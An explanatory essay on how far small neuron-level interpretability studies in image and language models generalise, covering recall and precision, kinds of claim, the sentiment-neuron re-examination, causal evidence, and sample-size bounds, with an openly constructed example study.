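# Judging whether a small interpretability study generalises to a whole model

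## What a neuron-level finding is and what "the whole model" means

Interpretability researchers try to describe an AI system's internal computations in terms people can understand. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, sorts methods for looking inside a neural network by the part they explain: single weights, single neurons, small subnetworks, or the activity of a whole layer. Single neurons are convenient to start with because each produces one number per input, and a person can look at the inputs that make that number large. A typical neuron-level paper presents a method, shows a few neurons on which it works, and draws a conclusion about the network. How well the evidence supports that conclusion depends on what the researchers examined and what they mean by "the network", which is often unclear.

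### Neurons, activations and concepts

An image classifier, for example, is a network that receives a photograph and returns a score for each possible class. It computes in layers, and each layer works on the numbers that the previous one produced. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for one input. In the convolutional networks common in image work, a unit applies the same filter at every position of the picture, so it produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, instead of a single number. Researchers usually count the whole channel as one neuron and take the average or the maximum of the grid as its activation. This loses information. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to a small dog in one corner can have the same average as one that responds faintly to fur all over the picture.

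ResNet-50 is an old classifier with 50 layers, but researchers were still testing new explanation methods on it in 2025. *Food Recipe Recommendation Based on Ingredients Detection Using Deep Learning* (2022) describes its convolutional layers after the first as four blocks, whose outputs have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. The last block therefore has 2,048 neurons at its output.

To study these neurons, a researcher records their activations on a collection of inputs called the probing dataset. A common choice is the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The validation set holds 50,000 images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The classes do not cover the visual world evenly. Dog breeds account for 120 of them, so about one image in eight shows a dog.

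A concept is a property that an input has or lacks, such as containing a dog. An explanation is a short description of the inputs a neuron responds to, for instance "dogs". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) represents a neuron *k* by the list of its activations *a*ₖ(*x*₁), …, *a*ₖ(*x*ₙ) on images *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ. It represents a concept *t* by a second list, with 1 for each image that has the concept and 0 for each that lacks it. (Where several people rate an image, the entry can be the share who saw the concept.) Judging an explanation then means comparing the two lists. The paper fits the evaluations of 19 earlier studies into this scheme, although they look very different on the surface.

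### The usual workflow

The researcher runs every image of the probing dataset through the network and records the neuron's activation for each. She then looks at the few images with the highest activations (the top-activating images) and names what they share. If the top five all show airplanes, the explanation is "airplanes". Software can also do the naming. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) matched neurons against a labelled collection of visual concepts, and *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) used a model that links images to text.

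Researchers stop at the top few images mostly because checking more would take too much human time. Running the images through the network once gives an activation for every image, but a person has to look at an image to say whether it has the concept. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) starts from this imbalance. At the end of the workflow, the researcher has 50,000 activations for the neuron and perhaps ten human judgements about the concept.

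Some studies also edit the neuron, for example by forcing its output to zero, and observe how the network's answers change. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, carried out the whole sequence on VGG-16, another older classifier, which had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Neuron 150, one of 512 in the last convolutional layer, matched airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes such as airfields and hangars. They used a second model to mark where objects lay in each image, then compared the airplane regions with the regions where the neuron's activation was in its top 1%. The overlap was 9.0%, the best match among 1,825 candidate concepts. Their summary counted a neuron as a match if the overlap was at least 4%, so "detects airplanes" here describes a partial match.

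For the editing step, they tested which neurons the network needs to recognise a ski resort. The four neurons whose individual removal lowered accuracy most responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. With all four switched off, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the twenty most important switched off, it fell to 53.5%, where chance is 50%. They ranked the neurons on training images and measured these accuracies on separate images, so the drops are not limited to the images used to choose the neurons.

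Editing answers a different question from naming. Split the network at the neuron's layer, and its output for an image *x* is

output(*x*) = *g*(*a*ₖ(*x*), *a*₍rest₎(*x*)),

where *a*₍rest₎ stands for the activations of all the other neurons in the layer and *g* for everything the later layers compute. The explanation "airplanes" is a rough description of the step from *x* to *a*ₖ(*x*). The switching-off experiment probes *g*. A neuron can respond to airplanes very reliably and still make almost no difference to the classifier's answer; networks contain many neurons that a researcher can remove without loss, and Räuker and colleagues list these "frivolous" neurons among the hazards of the field. A paper that reports only top-activating images has evidence about the first of the two relations and none about *g*.

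### Recall and precision

An explanation can be too broad or too narrow, and it takes two measures to catch both faults. Call a neuron active on an image when its activation passes some threshold, say the top 5% of its activations on the probing dataset. Let *A* be the set of images on which the neuron is active and *C* the set of images that fit the explanation. Then

recall = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*A*|

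precision = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|

Recall is the share of activating inputs that match the explanation, and precision is the share of matching inputs that activate the neuron.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a neuron is active only on the first three, so the correct explanation is "pets".

| Explanation | Recall | Precision |
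|---|---|---|
| pets | 1 | 1 |
| animals | 1 | 0.5 |
| dogs | 0.67 | 1 |

Recall gives "animals" the same perfect score as "pets", and precision gives "dogs" the same perfect score as "pets". Even the explanation "pictures" has perfect recall for every neuron in every image classifier. The usual method of looking at top-activating images and asking whether they fit the label measures only recall.

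Papers differ on which measure they call precision and which they call recall. The definitions above treat the explanation as a prediction of when the neuron will be active. It is equally valid to treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two names. Even the same researchers do not always keep to one convention. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) defines recall as the share of concept images that activate the neuron, which is precision in the sense used here. It is therefore safer to identify a measure by its denominator than by its name.

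### Four steps from one neuron to a model

A finding about one neuron on a few images could generalise to other inputs, other neurons in the same layer, other layers and behaviours of the same model, or other models. These are separate generalisations, and evidence for one is usually not evidence for another.

Generalising to other inputs means testing the same neuron on different images. Bau and colleagues did this for the airplane neuron using ImageNet, whose images the scene classifier had not seen in training. A simple threshold on the neuron's activation separated airliners and warplanes from everything else with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups, so guessing gives 50%). The explanation held on the new images, with exceptions, but it could have failed. Räuker and colleagues warn that an interpretation is valid only for the kind of data on which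 it has been tested. Even the choice of label can depend on the sample. When Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50's last block with between 100 and 50,000 probing images, one neuron's label varied between "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage".

A researcher cannot learn about a neuron's neighbours by testing that neuron on more images. She has to look at other neurons, preferably ones she did not choose for their clarity. Oikarinen and Weng had people assess the labels of 500 randomly chosen neurons, and the labels were a good match for 65.5% of them on average. That success rate makes the method useful, but a reader who had seen only the successes could not have estimated it.

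Layers differ in what their neurons respond to. In VGG-16, the neurons of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of object part, while those two layers earlier matched 28 and 25. A method that is good at naming whole objects could therefore look better on the last layer than on the rest of the network. Behaviours differ too. When Bau and colleagues removed all of the last convolutional layer except the twenty neurons most important for ski resorts, the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes with 77.7% accuracy, but its accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell to 2.1%. Those twenty neurons explain much of how the model recognises ski resorts, but very little of what else it does. It therefore makes sense to measure effects on both single behaviours and the whole model, as *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018)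 does by recording the loss in overall accuracy and the loss for each class whenever a neuron is removed. Anyone who studies circuits, the sets of neurons or connections said to carry out one behaviour, also has to get from that behaviour to the whole model.

A finding about one neuron cannot carry over directly to another model, because neuron 150 of one trained network has no particular relation to neuron 150 of another. A broader pattern might carry over, such as most scene classifiers having some neuron for airplanes, and so might the reliability of the method, but neither is safe to assume. Yan and colleagues repeatedly resampled the probing dataset and recorded how often a neuron received its most frequent label. For Network Dissection, the average was 79.2% on ResNet-50, 91.3% on ViT-B/16 (a transformer) and 27.8% on ConvNeXt-Base (a more recent convolutional network). Someone who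 had tested only the first two would have thought the method fairly stable.

### A constructed study

The following study is constructed. No such paper exists, and it will serve as the running example.

A team proposes a new method for labelling neurons. They pick five neurons by hand from the last block of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the method gives each a label. For each neuron, they show the ten images from the ImageNet validation set that activate it most. All 50 images fit their labels. The team concludes that the method "explains the model's neurons". They don't report how much money or computing time the method takes, and they don't include a scope statement specifying which inputs, neurons, layers and models the claim covers.

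| Step | What the team examined | What lies beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Other inputs | 10 images per neuron | 49,990 further validation images, and all new ones |
| Other neurons of the layer | 5 neurons | 2,043 neurons |
| Other layers and behaviours | The output of the last block, with no editing | 1,792 neurons at the outputs of the three earlier blocks, and the effect of any neuron on the 1,000 classes |
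| Other models | One trained network | Other training runs and other architectures |

Read literally, "the model's neurons" includes every layer, and "explains" suggests that the labels hold for more than ten pictures each. So the sentence takes the first three steps at once, and "explains" may also cover the effect on the output. It makes no claim about other models, though a reader who wants to use the method elsewhere will need one. The last block alone has 2,048 × 50,000 neuron-image pairs, or about 102 million, and the team judged 50 of them. The problem is that these 50 are not a random sample of any larger set. A modest random sample can reveal a good deal about a large collection, so the small fraction alone would not discredit the finding.

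The team's recall is perfect if "active" means "among the ten highest activations". If it means "in the top 5%", each neuron is active on 2,500 images, and the team looked at only ten of them. The team did not measure precision. Suppose that one of the five labels is "dogs". The validation set has 6,000 images from the dog-breed classes, 50 per breed, and the ten images the team looked at could all show the same breed. A neuron that responds to pugs but no other dogs would pass the team's test under the label "dogs".

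## What kind of claim a small study can support

The hypothetical team's claim that its method "explains the model's neurons" could mean several things, some of which need far more evidence than others. Five kinds of claim are common in neuron-level papers. An existence claim, that at least one neuron or circuit of some kind is present, needs the least evidence. A prevalence claim, the third in the table, is about what share of neurons, inputs or layers a finding holds for.

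| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron of this kind exists | One sound example | A search through every neuron that finds none |
| This neuron responds to X on all inputs | A check of every input, possible only for a fixed collection | One counterexample |
| Most neurons in the layer are like this | Confirmation for more than half of them; a random sample can make it probable | Failure for at least half of them; a random sample can make this probable |
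| The model works this way | Edits to the neurons that change the output as predicted, across the behaviour in question | Edits that lack the predicted effect |
| The method works in general | No finite test; success on many neurons and networks, chosen without regard to the result, makes it probable | One failure if the claim is "always", a low success rate if it is "usually" |

A single neuron can prove an existence claim ("some neurons do this") or disprove a universal claim ("all neurons do this"), but it is almost no evidence for or against a prevalence claim ("most neurons do this").

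Existence claims often contain a universal claim, which makes them harder to prove than they look. "There is a dog neuron in this layer" means that there is some neuron *k* such that, for every image *x*, *a*ₖ(*x*) is high if *x* shows a dog and low otherwise. One such neuron is enough to prove the claim, but a few images, such as ten pictures of pugs, are not enough to show that a neuron responds this way. In practice, researchers soften "every image" to "nearly every image", so a single exception no longer refutes the claim, which then depends on how high the neuron's recall and precision are.

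The table orders the claims by how much evidence they usually need, but each claim doesn't necessarily imply the one before. The account of how twenty neurons let VGG-16 recognise ski resorts could be correct even if none of the other 492 neurons in the layer resembled them.

A proof of concept shows that a method can work, but not how often it does. This is useful because a large test is hard to justify for a method that has never succeeded. The problem arises when a paper has only a proof of concept but its abstract makes the last claim in the table.

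### The case for studying a few neurons closely

Some researchers deliberately study only a handful of neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compares this approach to early microscopy. It argues that it is very hard to make reliably true statements about a whole network, whereas a small group of neurons is simple enough to test rigorously. An explanation of a circuit can be shown to be wrong, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) change. The paper accepts that statements about circuits are much narrower in scope than statements about the model's behaviour.

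Their main example is a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier. Each neuron seems to respond to curves at one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these really are curve detectors:

1. When they adjusted the pixels of an image to raise a neuron's activation, the result was an image of curves.
2. The ImageNet images with the highest activations showed curves at the expected orientation, and those with moderate activations showed poorer or slightly rotated curves.
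3. Artificial curves activated the neurons as expected, while straight lines and sharp corners did not activate them strongly.
4. As they rotated an image, one neuron gradually fell silent and the neuron for the next orientation became active.
5. The weights leading into the neurons amount to a readable procedure for detecting curves.
6. The neurons that receive their output respond to circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves.
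7. When the researchers set all the weights by hand to carry out that procedure, the artificial neurons behaved much like the originals.

Seven different tests are stronger evidence than seven repetitions of one test, because they can go wrong in different ways. For example, many of the images that most strongly activate one of the neurons, number 379, are photographs of clocks. Someone who looked only at those images would probably label the neuron "clocks". Looking at a hundred more top-activating images might not correct the mistake, but testing the neuron on a plain drawn arc would.

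Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied the same family at greater length in *Curve Detectors*, and separated four claims that "this neuron detects curves" can combine. These are that the neurons respond to curves themselves and not to something that tends to accompany them (causality), that they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures (generality), that they have no important second function (purity), and that together they cover all orientations (family). Each claim has its own tests. For purity, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing the activations. The images came from the whole range of neuron 379's activations, so this test could reveal a second function that would not show up in the top-activating images alone. The curves clustered at the high end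 of that range.

Some results were less clean. Neuron 379 is active in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and clear curves are rare in photographs. Once the researchers allowed for how common each level of activation is, most images labelled as curves seemed to fall where the neuron was weakly active or inactive, which would mean that only a small share of images with curves activate it strongly. (The researchers call this share recall; under the definitions used earlier, with the explanation as the prediction, it is precision.) They attribute the result at least partly to labelling errors, and declined to publish a precision-recall curve for that reason. Instead, they weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, and on that measure curves and imperfect curves account for 55%. This choice is defensible, since a barely active neuron has little influence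 on later layers, but they made it after seeing that the simpler measure looked bad. The artificial curves also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the neurons' activation by several standard deviations.

The evidence that curve detectors exist is very good, and this was the claim Cammarata and colleagues most wanted to establish. They wrote for readers who doubted that neurons ever track a property we can name, and said that convincing them that at least curve detectors exist would be a substantial step. A follow-up paper, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), rebuilt the detection procedure from the network's weights.

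The broader claims in *Zoom In* have weaker support. Olah and colleagues believe that the typical neuron, or sometimes a combination of neurons, is understandable, but they base this on thousands of hours of experience and give no count. They also suggest that similar features form across different models. They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as InceptionV1, but they call this evidence anecdotal. They also describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which rules out the strongest version of their view, that every neuron stands for one concept. Gorton (2024) studied the early layers of InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of them active at a time. The study found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable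 help represent interpretable features. The share of neurons that researchers can label individually may therefore differ from the share that help represent features they can understand.

### Small samples in psychology

The most developed defence of small samples comes from psychology, where failed replications have led journals to ask for more participants. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, object that some of the field's most durable results came from very few people. Ebbinghaus worked out his law of forgetting by testing only himself. Papers in vision science often report two or three observers, and Smith and Little see no sign of a replication crisis there. They think this works because the researchers measure precisely, test exact mathematical predictions, and take many measurements from each person. If the hypothesis is about a process inside an individual, each participant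 is a complete experiment, so a paper with six participants reports one study and five replications.

A simulation of reaction times supports this. In each simulated participant, two experimental factors either interacted or did not, and each participant contributed 400 trials in each of four conditions. With four participants, testing each one separately detected a real interaction more than 90% of the time. A standard analysis of the group average did about as well when all four had the interaction. If any of them lacked it, the group analysis's detection rate fell from nearly 100% to about 30%, because averaging hid a difference between participants that the separate tests made clear.

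The parallel is fairly close, with neurons as participants and images as trials. Networks also suit this kind of work because they don't tire, so a researcher can record as many activations as she likes. But the argument applies to studies with few participants and many trials, and the constructed study has few of both, with five neurons and ten images each. The curve detector work is a much better match, with about ten neurons and many images per neuron.

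The argument also depends on how alike the individuals are. Human observers perform similarly on many visual tasks, so matching results from three are evidence about a fourth. Ten curve detectors that behave alike are likewise evidence about an eleventh, but the same layer also contains neurons that do entirely different things. A claim about "most neurons in this layer" estimates a property of a population, and Smith and Little accept that larger samples of individuals are appropriate for that purpose.

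### Three assumptions that a picture invites

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) worry that a striking picture of a neuron's preferred input can lead readers to make three assumptions: that the picture is representative of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the neuron's behaviour is representative of the network's. These correspond roughly to the second, fourth and third claims in the table. A reader who makes all three has gone from an existence claim to a claim about the whole model without any new evidence.

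The first assumption can fail even when a researcher does everything correctly. Leavitt and Morcos cite an example from Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to images of random static. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static that activates the neuron in practice.

For the second assumption, Leavitt and Morcos turn to experiments on class selectivity, a measure of how much a neuron's activation varies between classes of input. If a network relied mainly on its selective neurons, removing them should do the most damage. In earlier experiments by Morcos and others, networks with more selective neurons did no better on new images, and sometimes did worse. Removing neurons from a finished network is an imperfect test because the network was trained with those neurons present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained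 networks with a penalty on selectivity, and found that reducing it did little harm and sometimes improved performance. They also cite contrary evidence from language models, in which removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

They regard proof of existence as a weak result, and show how to improve on it with a series of hypotheses. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network" is too vague to test. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable, but finding some gives little evidence about whether they matter. "Removing them should lower accuracy" is better, because it predicts the effect of an intervention. Their strongest version predicts, for example, that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes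 a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on patterns spread across many neurons, in which case removing such a pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Leavitt and Morcos make an exception for existence claims that people had strong prior reason to doubt, and the curve detector papers addressed readers who had such doubts. Leavitt and Morcos list work by Olah and colleagues among studies whose claims rest only on visualisation or qualitative properties. That seems too harsh, because the curve detector papers also used artificial stimuli and hand-set weights. The objection is sound against anyone who takes the curve detectors as evidence of how InceptionV1 classifies photographs in general.

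### The sentiment neuron

One neuron in a language model is a good test of both positions because a second team re-examined it. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 neurons to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They fed it new reviews and trained a simple classifier on its final activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The classifier relied heavily on one neuron. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on that neuron alone gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 neurons. They concluded that this neuron held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

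They also fixed the neuron's value while the network generated new reviews. The reviews were positive when the value was fixed at the positive end and negative when it was fixed at the negative end, although some of the negative reviews included positive sentences.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) repeated the classification with the published weights on four collections of reviews. They trained one classifier on all the neurons, one on all but the sentiment neuron, and one on the sentiment neuron alone.

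| Accuracy (%) | All neurons | Sentiment neuron deleted | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Deleting the sentiment neuron made almost no difference. The researchers then trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each using 100 neurons drawn at random. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron. Each draw had only about a 2.4% chance of including that neuron, so it can't explain the result.

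The original inference went wrong at a specific point. Write *S* for the sentiment neuron and *R* for the other 4,095. Radford and colleagues had found that

accuracy(*S* and *R*) − accuracy(*S*) = 0.58 percentage points,

so the other neurons *add* little to what *S* already provides. It doesn't follow that they *contain* little. To find that out, one has to measure accuracy(*R*), which on IMDB is 91.77%. Information about sentiment is present many times over in this network, and a test of one copy cannot reveal how many others there are.

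Retraining supported the existence claim. Donnelly and Roegiest trained the model again from scratch and found another strongly predictive neuron, as a team at NVIDIA had done before them. In both retrained models, the neuron had high values for negative reviews, the reverse of the original. The claim that this neuron is the only important place where the model stores sentiment failed. That claim is a version of the second assumption that Leavitt and Morcos describe.

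Critics can overstate a result too. Leavitt and Morcos report that removing the neuron had little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. But Donnelly and Roegiest, who ran the experiment, removed it from the inputs of a separate classifier, which they then retrained. They did not remove it from the running language model and observe what the model wrote. Their result shows where the information is available, so it doesn't contradict Radford and colleagues' finding that changing the neuron changes the text.

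Donnelly and Roegiest also found a weakness that ordinary test data had not revealed. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every review in the Stanford test set, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the neurons fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. The final activations depend heavily on the last few words. So for short reviews, the claim "predicts the sentiment of the review" held on the test data but not on all inputs.

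Later work found a similarly simple representation of sentiment in larger language models, though not necessarily in a single neuron as in the 2017 study. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction (a weighted combination of many activations) mostly captures sentiment across a range of models and tasks, and that intervening on this direction affects the models' behaviour.

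### From correlation to mechanism

The sentiment neuron's accuracy and the experiment that fixed its value are different kinds of evidence. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. The paper's example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. Let *h* be the activations at some layer, and let *y* be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

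On the lowest rung is association. A researcher collects prompts, records *h*, and finds that it predicts refusal:

*p*(*y* | *h*) ≠ *p*(*y*).

This supports the claim that one can read refusal from this layer, but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode another concept, such as the mention of a weapon, that affects both *h* and the refusal.

The middle rung is intervention. The researcher replaces the activations with a chosen value *h̃*, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and compares

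*p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)) with *p*(*y*),

where "do" marks a value that she has set instead of observed. If the refusal rate changes, she can say that intervening here changes refusal under the conditions she tested. She can't yet say that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

The top rung is for counterfactual claims about a single case, such as the claim that a particular change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. Such a claim covers only that one run of the model. To extend it to other prompts, the researcher also needs an account of how the parts of the network depend on one another.

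Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often make claims that need a higher rung of causal evidence than the one they report. In automated interpretability, for instance, software writes a description of a feature and checks whether the description predicts when the feature is active on new text. This shows an association, but papers then report that the feature corresponds to the concept in the description, which suggests a role in the computation that nobody has tested. Similarly, a team removes a circuit, sees the behaviour change on its test prompts, and calls the circuit a key mediator of the behaviour. That is an intervention, but the result doesn't exclude other circuits that would have passed the same test. Often the claim grows through a change of verb, from "is active on" to "detects", then "represents", then "controls", although only "is active on" describes what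 was measured.

The sentiment neuron fits this account well. Its 92.30% accuracy is an association, and the reviews written with its value fixed are an intervention. Neither shows that this neuron alone stores sentiment, because both results would look the same if the model stored it in hundreds of neurons. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart an equivalence class. Deleting the neuron and training on random groups of others separated the two possibilities.

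One practical objection is that if an edit reliably does what an engineer wants, it may not matter whether she has found the unique mechanism. Some researchers now favour judging methods by measurable usefulness for this reason. That seems right as long as she claims only that the edit works on the cases she tested. Joshi and colleagues reply that she will also want to know when the edit should work on other cases, and they point to edits that worked on a test set but became unreliable when the inputs changed.

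The ladder covers only the relation a study has tested, while the table of five claims also covers how far the result extends. An intervention on twenty prompts is better evidence about mechanism than a correlation on 50,000, but it gives little evidence about how far the result extends beyond those prompts.

### How common evaluation by example is

Many papers support only the weakest kind of claim, and some don't measure even an association across a dataset. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced a method for explaining AI systems, all from major conferences over seven years. One in three evaluated the method only with selected examples, and one in five tested it with users.

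These figures cover all kinds of explanation methods, so the rate for neuron-level work could be higher or lower, and they predate the recent growth in language model research. Relying on examples isn't always a fault, since a few may be enough for a paper that claims only a proof of concept. We can't tell from the review how many of these papers claimed more than that, but it does show that the constructed study is realistic.

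### Classifying the constructed study

The hypothetical team's evidence proves that the last block of its ResNet-50 contains at least five neurons whose ten highest activations fall on images that match the method's label. This is an existence claim, and the evidence is also a proof of concept because the method has produced a matching label at least once.

The ten images cannot support even a slightly stronger existence claim, such as "the block contains a dog neuron", because they could all show pugs. Cammarata and colleagues studied only about twice as many neurons, but they could make the stronger claim about curves because they also examined weak activations, responses to drawn stimuli and the weights.

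The 50 images contain no counterexample to the second claim in the table, that each label holds on all inputs, but they are top-activating images, where a counterexample is least likely to turn up. The fourth claim has no support, because the team edited nothing. The method's general success rate is also unknown, because the study covers only one hand-picked set of successes on one network.

The team actually claimed that the method "explains the model's neurons", with no exceptions. The most charitable reading is that it labels most of them correctly, which is a prevalence claim. In the last block alone, the labels would have to be correct for at least 1,025 neurons, and five hand-picked neurons can't be used to estimate how often the labels are correct for the rest.

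## How many images are enough for one neuron

The team showed ten images for each of the study's five neurons, and all fit their labels. Suppose that one neuron's ten images were drawn at random from the 2,500 validation images on which it is active (its top 5%), an assumption more generous than the study warrants. How many of the other 2,490 could still fail to fit the label?

### When every image fits

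Call an activating image a miss if it does not fit the label, and let *p* be the share of misses among all activating images, so that recall is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* random images contain no miss at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For ten images, this gives a bound of 26%, so a label that fits all ten could still be wrong for a quarter of the images that activate the neuron. The bound means that if *p* were higher than 26%, fewer than one in twenty samples of ten images would contain no errors. It does not mean that *p* has a 95% probability of being below 26%.

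For larger samples, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. They credit the formula to Hanley and restrict it to samples of more than 30.

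| Random images, all fitting | Upper bound on the miss rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A single miss raises the bound noticeably. One miss in ten images gives 39%, and one miss in 59 gives 7.8%.

These figures are for one neuron. If the team wants 95% confidence that the bounds for all five neurons hold at once, it can allow each bound a 1% chance of error instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any error among the five to at most 5%. Ten clean images per neuron then give an upper bound of 37% on the miss rate, and lowering that bound to 5% takes 90.

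All of this concerns recall. Measuring precision requires a second sample, drawn at random from the images that fit the label. For the neuron labelled "dogs", you would draw from the 6,000 dog photographs and count how many activate it. If the neuron responds only to pugs, a random dog photograph has a 1 in 120 chance of activating it, so two or three draws would almost certainly show that the label is too broad. A small random sample can catch a badly wrong label this way, but it can't reliably distinguish a label that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time.

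### Fifty images from five neurons

Pooling the images gives 50 clean images out of 50, and an upper bound of 5.8% instead of 26%. That bound would be fair for the average miss rate of these five neurons (still pretending that the images were random). It is much too optimistic for how well the method labels neurons in general, because the 50 images are not 50 independent tests of the method. If the method has labelled a neuron correctly, it will tend to be right on all ten of that neuron's images, and if it hasn't, it will tend to be wrong on many of them.

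Let ρ be the correlation between the results for two images of the same neuron, and σ² the variance of a single result. The sum of *m* results for one neuron has variance *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from the pairs. Divide by *m*² and the variance of their average is

(σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets, called the design effect, is how many times larger correlation makes the variance than it would be with *m* independent results. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would give the same variance. With ten images per neuron and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 50 images are equivalent to about nine independent observations.

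| Correlation within a neuron | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 26 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 9 | 28% |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 45% |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. It can't be estimated from the team's data, because all 50 results are the same and an estimate requires variation. The last column is also approximate, because the design effect is exact for the variance of an average but not in the zero-miss formula. Under one standard model, in which miss rates follow a beta distribution across neurons with the same correlation of 0.5, the bound is about 19% instead of 28%. Both bounds are several times the 5.8% obtained by pooling.

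Adding more images per neuron hardly helps. As *m* grows, the effective sample size of *k* neurons approaches *k*/ρ, which is ten for five neurons and a correlation of 0.5. The team's effective sample size is already nine. If the team had used the same 50 judgements on 50 random neurons, with one image each, it would have had 50 independent observations of the method but learned very little about any single neuron. How best to divide the judgements depends on whether the claim is about a neuron or about the method.

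### Treating the chosen images as the population

Psychologists encountered the same problem decades ago with words instead of images. An experimenter shows participants a few nouns and a few verbs, finds a difference, and reports it as a difference between nouns and verbs in general. The statistics account for variation between participants but not between words. Clark (1973) named this error in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. A factor is a "fixed effect" if the tested levels are the only ones of interest, and a "random effect" if they represent a larger population. The fallacy is to analyse the chosen words as a fixed effect and then draw conclusions about the whole language.

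Raaijmakers et al. (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, described the critique's influence on the analysis of language and memory experiments as profound, although they wrote to correct misconceptions about it. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, showed how large the error can be by simulating experiments with no real effect. They tested these with the two usual statistics, one that allows for variation among participants and one that allows for variation among words. In extreme cases, each statistic on its own produced false positives at least ten times as often as it should have.

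The lesson spread poorly between fields. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, sampled 100 brain-imaging experiments at random and judged that 63 of them should have allowed for variation among stimuli. They knew of no primary study in the field that had allowed for variation among both participants and stimuli. They illustrated the problem with two possible titles for the same paper. In one, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak"; in the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Nearly every researcher would prefer the second title, which needs more evidence.

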